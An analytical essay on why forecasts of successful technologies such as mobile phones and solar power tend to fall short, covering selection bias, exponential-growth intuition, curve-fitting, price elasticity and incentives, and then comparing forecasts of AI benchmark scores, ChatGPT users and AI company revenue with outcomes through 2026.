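The pattern of famous underestimates could arise even if forecasters had no bias. If they expect each of a hundred new technologies to reach a size of 10 units, and ninety reach 1 while the other ten reach 91, their forecasts are correct on average. But anyone who remembers only the ten largest technologies will see only underestimates.

| | Number | Total forecast | Total outcome | Forecast ratio | Log error |
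|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Successes | 10 | 100 | 910 | 9.1 | 0.96 |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | −0.80 on average |

The forecasts are right on average, so an investor with an equal stake in every technology would earn exactly the expected amount. But 90% of the forecasts are ten times too high, and every success is about nine times as large as forecast. Anyone who studies only the successes will find that forecasters underestimated all of them.

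The forecasters underestimated the successes because they couldn't tell which ten technologies would succeed. Suppose better forecasters could narrow the candidates down to twenty, half of which succeed. They would forecast 46 for each of the twenty and 1 for each of the rest, and the successes would turn out only twice as large as forecast. Both sets of forecasts are unbiased on average, since each adds up to the right total, but the second contains more information about which technologies will succeed.

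A forecaster who reports medians will underestimate the successes by even more. If the forecaster can't tell the technologies apart, the median outcome is 1, so a median forecast would be exactly right for ninety of them and 91 times too low for the other ten. A history that covered only those ten would make the forecast look badly wrong, even though it was honest.

Looking only at forecasts that got the direction right can have the same effect. If all hundred technologies started at 1, only ten grew, so a forecast of 10 got the direction right only for those ten, and it was too low each time. If they had all started at 0.1, every technology would have grown and every forecast would have had the right direction, but 90% would have been too high. Nuclear power followed this second pattern, growing a great deal but much less than forecasters expected. Whether forecasts with the right direction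 are usually too low therefore depends partly on how far the disappointing technologies grow before they stop.

The example also shows why it would be a mistake to correct every new forecast for the errors on past successes. The successes were about nine times larger than forecast, but multiplying all the forecasts by nine would make them almost exactly right only for those ten technologies. The forecasts for the other ninety would be 90 times too high, and the total would be nine times too high.

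Choosing cases by their forecasts creates a bias in the other direction. If forecasts vary, the highest ones will include many that are high by mistake. EP Vantage's *Blockbuster Expectations Don't Always Translate to Market Reality* (2013) reviewed five years of drugs that analysts had expected to be blockbusters or nearly so. The drugs with the highest expectations often fell short, while others far exceeded low expectations. The rail forecasts may have a similar problem. A high passenger forecast helps get a line built, and only built lines have passengers to count, so the study may overstate how optimistic rail forecasters are in general.

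### Forecasts made after success was visible

Not knowing which technologies will succeed is a good explanation for the low mobile-phone forecasts of the early 1980s, when the service barely existed. It explains later forecasts less well, because by then forecasters knew the technologies had succeeded. Mobile phones already had about 75 million users in 1995, and the previous round of forecasts had been too low, yet the new forecasts were too low as well. The IEA likewise kept expecting solar power to level off long after the market had passed its early projections.

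In the imaginary example, the ten successes might have reached a size of 20 halfway through while the others were still at 1. Competent forecasters would then raise their forecasts for the ten and lower them for the rest. If their forecasts for the ten were still far too low, something would have to be wrong with how they thought about growth, since they would know by then which technologies were ahead.

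But a technology that is ahead halfway through may not succeed in the end. World nuclear capacity had grown by 29% a year in the decade before 1975, and internet traffic had risen about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996. Both looked at least as successful as mobile phones did in 1995, and forecasters then greatly overestimated their growth. Choosing mobile phones and solar power because they kept growing is still choosing by outcome, only at a later stage.

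People also chose these series after seeing the errors. Nobody would have spent years charting the IEA's solar projections if they had been about right. Suppose forecasters revisit each of fifty technologies four times, far enough apart for the errors to be independent, and are equally likely to be too low or too high each time. By luck alone, about three technologies will be underestimated all four times, so a historian looking for a long run of underestimates would probably find one.

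Luck still doesn't explain the solar power forecasts very well. The IEA's projections were repeatedly too low by a factor of six or more, and treating the direction of each error as a coin toss doesn't explain errors that large. The errors also had an identifiable cause, which was the assumption that annual additions would stop growing almost at once. Forecasters of the mobile market also assumed a sharp slowdown that didn't come. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the errors came from a real bias in how these forecasters treated growth, and not just from bad luck.

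The bias does not necessarily extend to other technologies, and trying to correct for it by projecting recent growth forward can produce a much larger error. If nuclear capacity had kept growing by 29% a year from 1975, it would have reached more than 50,000 GW by 2000, about 150 times the actual figure. The IAEA's forecast was only ten times too high.

The futurists Luu reviewed often made this mistake. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years, medical advances would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. At the time, life expectancy in the United States was rising by about 0.2 years annually. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead. Luu also found that Alvin Toffler, who wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, often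 picked trends that were about to stop.

When a technology is already selling well, getting cheaper and growing quickly, forecasters who assume an early slowdown can underestimate it for decades without correcting themselves. The evidence for this is strong in solar power and fairly strong in mobile phones, but it does not establish the broader claim that forecasts of new technology are usually too low. It also doesn't show how often such slowdowns happen, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that the next cautious forecast will be too low.

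In a fair test, researchers would pick a date, such as 1995, and list every technology whose use had grown by at least 25% a year for the previous decade. They would then compare the forecasts current then with the outcomes for the whole list, including technologies that few people now remember, and report the median log error. AI might well qualify for such a list today, depending on how one measures its use.

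The closest study may be *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, but it measured cost rather than adoption, and its six energy technologies were too closely related to count as independent cases.

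## Why forecasts of successful technologies fall short

Forecasters kept underestimating mobile phones and solar power after both were clearly succeeding, so the difficulty of picking winners explains at most part of the error. Psychologists have found that people misjudge compound growth, and statistical research shows that curves fitted to early sales tend to level off too soon. Forecasters may also assume that a technology's price and uses will stay the same, or choose a cautious number to protect their reputations. It matters which of these causes applied, because some would make a forecast a fifth too low and others thirty times too low.

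### Intuition about compound growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment on how people judge exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, believe it was the first. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In one such series, 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches 22,026.

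In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers report that people correctly multiplied by the same factor at every step, but the factor was much too small. When the series grew by a factor of e^b per step, they used αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β usually below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, someone would multiply by 1.22 each time instead of 2.72 and arrive at about 400, when the correct answer is 55 times larger.

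Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students the same curves, described by three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as the answers from students who saw three. The likely reason is that people judge growth from the gaps between neighboring numbers, and those gaps are smaller when more numbers describe the same curve. If this carries over to markets, monthly sales figures will make growth seem slower to an analyst than annual figures would.

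Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that people extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. People also estimate growth better when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 Swiss students how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. The correct answer was about a million. Students who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, which is 67 times too low and not far above the 8,600 they would have reached by ignoring compounding. Those who read that cases doubled every three days gave a median of 256,000, about four times too low. At the slower rate of 9% a day, where the answer was about 13,000, the median was 5,000 for students given the percentage and 15,000 for those given the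 doubling time. Most of the students believed that the other participants would guess too low, so awareness of the bias evidently doesn't remove it.

Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about investments and let them use calculators or ask friends. They assumed that each person compounds only a share α of the growth rate and adds the rest as simple interest. To such a person, something that grows at a rate i for T years appears to multiply by

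(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

About a third of the sample had an α of zero, meaning they ignored compounding completely, and the median α was 0.6. A technology that grows by 50% a year multiplies 3,325-fold in 20 years. Someone with the median α would expect 194-fold growth, too low by a factor of 17, and someone with an α of zero would expect 11-fold growth, too low by a factor of 302.

Charts don't reliably solve the problem. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. A logarithmic scale reduced this bias, but in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants who used a log scale overestimated growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous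 five days, a period they had just lived through. Their average estimates were close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Errors of this size could account for most of the famous underestimates. But the participants were mostly guessing, while telecoms analysts use spreadsheets to calculate growth. The mobile forecasters of 1995 compounded correctly but wrongly assumed that growth would slow sharply. Intuition may still have played a part if they tried the recent growth rate and rejected the result because it felt absurd. This is plausible but hard to prove, because forecasters rarely publish the numbers they reject.

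### Estimating the ceiling from early sales

A forecaster who fits a curve to past sales doesn't have to guess the growth rate but still has to estimate where growth will stop. A common choice is the logistic curve:

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t0 is the date when N reaches half of K. Long before t0, the exponential term is so large that the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to Ke^(r(t − t0)), which is exponential growth. At that stage, a curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a later midpoint gives nearly the same numbers. The table compares two such curves, both with r = 0.3. The second has a midpoint 7.7 years after the first.

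| Year | Users if the ceiling is 10 million | Users if the ceiling is 100 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 1% |
| 5.5 | 500,000 | 524,000 | 5% |
| 8 | 1 million | 1.1 million | 10% |
| 15.3 | 5 million | 9.1 million | 82% |

One market will end up ten times the size of the other, but for eight years their curves differ by 10% or less, which is easy to miss in noisy sales figures.

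Marketing researchers often use the Bass model, which separates two reasons for adopting a product:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

Here m is the ceiling, so m − N people have yet to adopt. Each year a fraction p of them adopt independently, and a further fraction qN/m adopt because other people have. Suppose m is 100 million, p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. The number of new adopters starts at 1 million a year, rises to 4.5 million when 10 million people have the product and 10.5 million when 50 million have it, then falls to 3.7 million when 90 million have it. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve.

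Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later years. Each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling on adopters by about 5%. They also note that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. A company that updated such a forecast every year could conclude each time that its market was nearly full.

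Part of this drift could be real, since populations grow and prices change. But Van den Bulte and Lilien found about the same drift in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right and the ceiling never moved. Under conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low, a log error of only 0.1. They attribute the drift to data that are too sparse for the number of unknowns, and it got worse when they made the model more flexible. The bias may differ between products, since *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates drift in opposite directions depending on how the adoption curve is skewed.

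The error is larger when the data end earlier. Wagenvoort (2026) simulated thousands of logistic curves with a little noise in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, and fitted each one using 50 annual observations. When the last observation was at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the true ceiling. The bias persisted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible, although the estimated growth rates were about right throughout. Another common fitting method had a better median, at 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

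Wagenvoort suggests this bias could help explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The fitted curves were also slightly too high at first and much too low later.

Correcting the bias is difficult. Wagenvoort's method simulates many curves with the same growth rate and noise as the real data, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and scales up the estimate from the real data to compensate. It works well when there is little noise, but solar data are about five times noisier than the main simulations. The method gives 9,035 GW of solar capacity by 2030, which Wagenvoort presents as a demonstration. Reaching that figure would require capacity to grow by 30% a year and installations in 2030 to be more than three times those in 2025. Most forecasters currently expect little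 growth in installations, so the correction may well be too large.

A second method in the thesis draws on the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. In backtests, its forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, though the sample left out technologies that had not matured. Even with fifty years of data, the method puts solar power's ceiling anywhere from seven to more than 300 times today's output.

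### Forecasts at today's price

Curve fitting treats the ceiling as a fixed number, but for most products it depends on the price. Economists measure this dependence by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, a change in price from P1 to P2 multiplies demand by

(P2/P1)^ε

With an elasticity of −1.5, a 90% fall in price multiplies demand by 0.1^(−1.5), or about 32. A forecaster who measured demand perfectly at today's price would miss all of that growth and have a log error of 1.5. The table shows how the effect of a 90% price fall varies with the elasticity.

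| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Up 3.2-fold | Down 68% |
| −1 | Up 10-fold | Unchanged |
| −1.5 | Up 32-fold | Up 3.2-fold |
| −2 | Up 100-fold | Up 10-fold |

Ignoring the fall in price makes a forecast of quantity too low in every row. A forecast of revenue is too low only if the elasticity is more negative than −1. At −0.5, the revenue forecast is about three times too high, because customers buy more but pay much less for each unit.

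American mobile phones give a rough idea of how much price matters. The average bill fell by nearly two-thirds between 1985 and the mid-1990s. By then there were already 22 times as many subscribers as the famous forecast had predicted for 2000. If the price elasticity was −1.5, which is only a guess, cheaper service multiplied demand by 4.7 and accounts for half of the forecast's error on a log scale. The phones themselves also became much cheaper, so price probably accounts for more than that.

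Falling prices explain only part of solar power's growth. For the 10% annual fall in panel costs to account for all of the 44% annual growth, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about −3.5. Subsidies account for some of the rest. A constant elasticity also describes this market poorly, because solar competes with coal and gas to supply the same electricity. A small fall in price may change little while solar remains more expensive than the alternatives, but it can have a huge effect if it makes solar the cheapest option.

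Rising sales can also cause prices to fall further if costs follow Wright's law. Suppose that demand would grow by a factor D if the price never changed, that prices follow costs, and that cumulative production rises by the same factor as annual sales. If E is the size of the elasticity without its minus sign and b is the exponent in Wright's law, sales then grow by

D^(1/(1 − Eb))

Suppose D is 10, E is 1.5 and b is 0.32, which means that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Sales then grow 84-fold, and a forecaster who correctly foresaw the tenfold growth but ignored the falling price is too low by a factor of eight. If costs instead rise by 25% with each doubling, which is enough to reverse a 20% fall, b is −0.32 and sales grow 4.7-fold. The same forecast is then too high by a factor of about two.

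Forecasters who assume a constant price underestimate sales of technologies that get cheaper and overestimate sales of those that get more expensive. The first error is larger because falling costs raise sales, which lowers costs again, whereas rising costs reduce sales, which limits further cost increases. So even if as many technologies became more expensive as became cheaper, these forecasters would underestimate on average. This is a better reason to expect forecasts to be too low in general than any list of famous mistakes, though it applies only to forecasters who hold the price constant.

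### New users and new uses

The easiest way to estimate the market for a new technology is to count the people who buy the product it will replace. Those purchases are on record, so a skeptical manager can check the number. Early mobile forecasters thought mainly about drivers who might pay for a car phone, and Damodaran valued Uber using the money people already spent on taxis. This method leaves out everyone who never bought the old product because it was too expensive or inconvenient.

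Falling prices and new uses overlap as causes of growth, so treating them as entirely separate would count some growth twice. Suppose a product's price falls by 90%, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 among existing customers and −1.5 across the whole market, including people who have not yet bought the product. Existing customers buy 3.2 times as much, but total unit sales rise 32-fold, so new customers and new uses make up 90% of the final market. A company that predicted the price exactly and surveyed its existing customers perfectly would still forecast only a tenth of actual sales.

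Some uses of a technology depend on inventions that don't exist yet. A survey of car-phone owners in 1984 could not have asked how often they would use a phone to look at a website. Leaving these uses out of a forecast causes an error that has no obvious upper limit and that nobody can estimate in advance, because it depends on how small a part of the eventual market the first use turns out to be.

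Forecasters have also imagined many uses that never caught on. AT&T thought a million customers would want video calls, and Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining. Adding an allowance for unforeseen uses would have made both forecasts worse. Unforeseen uses look so important in hindsight partly because the technologies that turned out to have them are the ones that became famous.

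### Second waves of adoption

Groups of customers often adopt a technology one after another, which makes total adoption the sum of several S-curves. The total is especially misleading when one wave is ending and the next has barely begun. Suppose a product spreads first among businesses, with a ceiling of 10 million users, and then among households, with a ceiling of 100 million. Both waves follow logistic curves with r = 0.6, with midpoints in year 8 for businesses and year 20 for households.

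Annual growth in the number of users falls from 30% in year 9 to 11% in year 12, when the product has about 10 million users, only 8% of them in households. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve would reasonably conclude that the market was almost full. Growth picks up again in year 14, and the product eventually reaches 110 million users, eleven times as many as in year 12.

Mobile phones had a second peak of this kind in the early 1990s. Solar power may have had several, as one government after another began to support it. Wagenvoort notes that a lack of materials held solar power back between 2000 and 2010, and that policies in countries including Germany and China then boosted it.

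The data on the first wave in this example contain almost no information about the second, so fitting the curve more carefully would not help. A forecaster would have to look at the second group separately and ask what is stopping it from buying. If households stay away because the product costs $2,500, and the price is falling by a fifth each year, it is reasonable to expect a second wave. Without a specific reason like this, expecting another wave is just a way to avoid admitting that a market has reached its ceiling. Nuclear power's growth also slowed, and the next wave its promoters expect has not come.

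### The rewards for caution

Forecasters may also publish numbers lower than the ones they believe. In 1980, 109 million mobile subscribers would have equaled nearly half the American population, and the service had hardly any customers. An analyst who gave AT&T that forecast would have looked foolish for years before being proved right, and might well have lost the client. Forecasting too low along with everyone else does much less damage to a career.

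Unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low could have a large effect on an honest person's forecast. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the size of a market follow a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the forecaster is penalized three times as heavily for each order of magnitude too high as for each one too low, the best number to publish is the one with a 25% chance of proving too high, which is the median divided by 4.7. A promoter with the opposite incentives would publish the median multiplied by 4.7, so two people with identical beliefs could publish forecasts that differ by a factor of 22.

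The forecasts for mobile phones and nuclear power provide some evidence for both incentives, but it is harder to show that established companies forecast low to protect their existing products. AT&T's telephone business had a lot to lose from mobile phones, yet the company lobbied for them for more than a decade.

Incentives are therefore a poor explanation for forecasts erring in the same direction across all technologies. The IEA and commercial solar forecasters had little to gain from low numbers except a reputation for caution, but they made some of the most persistent underestimates.

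### How the causes compare

The table ranks the causes by how much they probably contribute to large underestimates by professional forecasters. The sizes are illustrative and rest on the assumptions above. They can't simply be multiplied, because new uses and second waves often result from lower prices.

| Cause | Size of the underestimate | If costs stop falling |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming today's price | 32-fold for a 90% price fall at an elasticity of −1.5 | Disappears, and reverses if costs rise |
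| Counting only existing uses | Tenfold in the example, with no clear limit | Shrinks, because fewer new uses become affordable |
| Missing a second wave | Elevenfold in the example | Shrinks if the next group was waiting for a lower price |
| Caution | About fivefold | Depends on who is forecasting |
| Fitting the ceiling too low | 1.25-fold, or 2.5-fold with very early data | Remains |
| Intuition about growth | Four- to 67-fold in experiments with fast growth | Shrinks as growth slows |

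Intuition ranks last among these explanations, even though it produces huge errors in experiments, because it is unclear how much of the bias remains when people calculate their forecasts. The bias may harm decisions more than forecasts, if executives reject a correct number because it looks ridiculous.

The ceiling bias has good statistical support but is too small to explain the worst errors. The IEA's early 2016 projection was too low by a factor of twelve by 2025, while a badly fitted ceiling would typically account for a factor of 2.5 at most. If panel costs fell at their long-run rate of 10% a year and the price elasticity of demand was −1.5, cheaper panels would have multiplied demand about fourfold over the nine years. That leaves a factor of three for policy, new uses and everything else. On these assumptions, price accounts for about half of the log error, as it does for mobile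 phones.

Correcting for these causes without checking whether costs are still falling would be a mistake. If a forecaster expects a 90% fall in price to raise demand 32-fold, but the price and everything else stay the same, the forecast will be 32 times too high. Assuming falling prices would have improved the forecasts for mobile phones and solar panels, but it would have made those for reactors and electrolysers, whose costs rose, even higher.

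## Forecasts of AI progress, users and revenue since 2021

Since 2021, researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies have made many numerical forecasts about AI that can now be checked. Most covered only a year or two, so errors about growth had far less time to compound than in AT&T's 20-year forecast of mobile subscribers. Some were still too low by a factor of three or four. Forecasters became fairly good at predicting AI models' test scores but were worse at predicting how much people would pay for the models. One of the companies selling the models made some of the largest errors about this spending.

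### Scores on mathematics problems

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. One benchmark, MATH, uses problems from mathematics contests. In August 2021 the best model could solve 6.9% of them. The Berkeley research group that had released MATH paid professional forecasters, through the platform Hypermind, to predict the best score on June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters expected about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The group's leader thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high.

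In June 2022 a model scored 50.3%, nearly the score forecast for 2025. That was about four times the forecast for 2022, a log error of 0.6. But the model's developers published the result on June 30, the day the forecast came due. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have been nearly twice the actual score. When progress comes in jumps like this, a single day's score is weak evidence of bias in the forecast.

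The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that 50% was far outside the range they considered likely. A second team, which the Berkeley group chose for its good record, gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% even in 2026. Hypermind's forecasters also expected too little progress on a broad academic exam and on recognizing actions in videos, but slightly too much on a test with deliberately misleading images.

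Some AI forecasters adjusted their predictions much faster than the IEA changed its solar projections. In July 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted the scores for June 2023 and came close on both MATH, where the best score was 69.6%, and the academic exam. But Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on the exam.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on many kinds of question. In the opening round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They had apparently not accounted for the best score's jump to 50% at about the time they answered. The AI specialists' final median forecast was 80%. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a Metaculus question, resolved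 at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

Benchmark scores usually cannot exceed 100%, so they are poorly suited to revealing tenfold forecasting errors. A forecast of 52%, for example, can be too low by a factor of at most 1.9. As scores approach the limit, there is less room for proportional error, so forecasts can look more accurate even if forecasters have not improved. Revenue has no such limit, so it is a better test of whether forecasters can judge scale.

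### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI developments through the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, helped analyze the 421 responses. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

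| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybersecurity contest problems (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.2 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
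| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive, since the score rose twentyfold and the median respondent was almost exactly right. However, while people were still answering, OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24%, which made the question much easier for late respondents. The worst error was on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny, and others seem not to have projected the existing trend forward.

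The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, even though these respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. Some of the error came from the survey, which gave the three companies' current annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion.

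The median respondent expected revenue to grow from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, and actual revenue would have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times. On a log scale, the outdated baseline accounts for about half of the error, and the rest comes from revenue growing about 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Epoch AI attributes less of the error to the baseline. It notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even a tripling from the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion.

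Poor data on current internet traffic had led to forecasts that were too high, but the AI survey's outdated figure led to forecasts that were too low. This kind of mistake is especially likely when a quantity is growing fast, because a figure only four months old may already be much too small.

The largest proportional error was on the question about public concern, where the forecast was 3.2 times the actual figure, a log error of −0.51, compared with 0.28 for revenue. Epoch AI found the revenue result more striking, perhaps because a gap of $14 billion looks bigger than a gap of 1.4 percentage points. The error on public concern is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than its size suggests. Hardly anyone in the polls chose the relevant answer, so sampling error matters a lot, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number.

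The size of a forecast's error can also depend on how revenue is measured. The survey asked for annualized revenue, or run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year and, in a growing company, is higher than the revenue earned over the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion and reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the companies' actual revenue for 2025 came very close to that. Their run rate, however, reached about $30.5 billion, 1.8 times her forecast.

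### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December, with a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. By the end of October, two of the companies had together passed that median. Anthropic's run rate was then about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's had been about $50 billion earlier that month (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). Unless revenue falls, the median will have been too low by at least a fifth, but the outcome will probably be well inside Cotra's range.

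Cotra's forecast was more accurate than the companies' own, which were lower even though the companies had the best data on current sales. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. If those multiples apply to run rates of roughly $21 billion and $9 billion at the start of the year, the companies expected to reach a combined run rate of about $82 billion at most.

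Extending the trend would have worked even better for Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of about tenfold a year to the company's past revenue. Projecting that rate from $9 billion gives $61 billion by the end of October. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that growth had slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025. Anyone who assumed the slower rate would have forecast about $46 billion, which was too low by a factor of 1.8. Forecasters of the mobile market made the same mistake in the early 1990s.

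Forecasts of what AI would be able to do in 2026 were also mostly too cautious. In January, Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored these forecasts early, in August, and estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Progress was furthest ahead of the forecasts in mathematics. Several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions, although Cotra had thought it unlikely that AI would produce a paper publishable in a top journal. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

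Cotra also expected the longest software task that AI could complete 50% of the time to reach 24 hours by December, up from just under five hours. By early March, that forecast looked clearly too low. According to gentic.news, a much weaker source, superforecasters also underestimated progress. In early May 2026, they expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, and a model reached that level within weeks. If task length doubles every seven months, as METR had earlier found, reaching that level seven months early means the year-end figure will be about twice the forecast.

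### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so quietly that many of its employees did not notice. A few started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an employee's account quoted in Willison (2023). OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

Every guess in the pool was therefore at least ten times too low, a log error of 1 or more, on a question that resolved in a week. The guesses came from people who worked at the company, but this was an office bet that nobody used for planning, and the story comes from one employee. The guesses may also have been sensible given what OpenAI had sold before. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's total revenue in 2022 was $28 million. Its earlier language models were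 niche products, and few people had experience of giving one to the public for free.

OpenAI's later forecasts of its users were too high. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had passed 800 million by October of that year, so unless it then lost users, the forecast ratio was between 0.8 and 1. The miss worried people inside the company because of its planned spending on computing, but the error was proportionally tiny compared with those in the bets on the first week.

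OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses. But by October, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, above the $46 billion or so implied by its reported budget for the whole year. Someone who looked only at the missed targets would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had been too optimistic overall.

### Anthropic's revenue forecasts

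Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly underestimated its future revenue. At the start of 2025, it expected $2 billion that year in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. The Information wrote in mid-2025 that projections like these "might have sounded crazy" when the companies made them. By then, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $4 billion a year.

In October 2025, Anthropic projected an annualized revenue run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026 in its base case and $26 billion in its best case, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025). It passed the best case almost nine months early. On April 6, 2026, it announced that its run rate had exceeded $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

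Anthropic also raised its forecast of actual sales in 2026 by about 20%, to as much as $18 billion, The Information reports. It described this as a quadrupling, which implies that sales in 2025 were about $4.5 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $33.2 billion. If it earns no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its 2026 total will be about $50 billion, nearly the $55 billion it had forecast for 2027.

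| Anthropic's forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of revenue in 2025, base case | About $4.5 billion | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| $4 billion of revenue in 2025, optimistic case | About $4.5 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| $20 billion run rate at the end of 2026, base case | $81 billion at October 31 | 4.1 so far | 0.61 |
| $26 billion run rate at the end of 2026, best case | $81 billion at October 31 | 3.1 so far | 0.49 |
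| Up to $18 billion of revenue in 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | 1.8 so far | 0.27 |
| $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 1.06 | 0.03 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported the forecast of second-quarter revenue when the quarter was two-thirds over, and the forecast was 6% too low. The base case from October 2025 was too low by a factor of four after little more than a year. Its log error grew by about 0.6 in that time, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 a year for the mobile-phone forecasts and 0.12 a year for the IEA's early 2016 solar projection.

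Anthropic assumed that its growth would slow sharply. Its run rate grew about ninefold in 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 implied growth of only 2.2- to 2.9-fold. The same assumption made forecasts of mobile phones and solar power too low. It was still reasonable, because technology companies with revenue above $1 billion very rarely double it in a year. Even the base case would have seemed ambitious to a forecaster who looked only at other companies.

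You and Bye suggest that AI systems for writing software became good enough in late 2025 to start a new wave of demand. They compare this with ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed. On this view, AI revenue grows in a series of S-curves, and nobody knows how many remain. The October forecast may have been a fair estimate of how much the earlier wave would grow.

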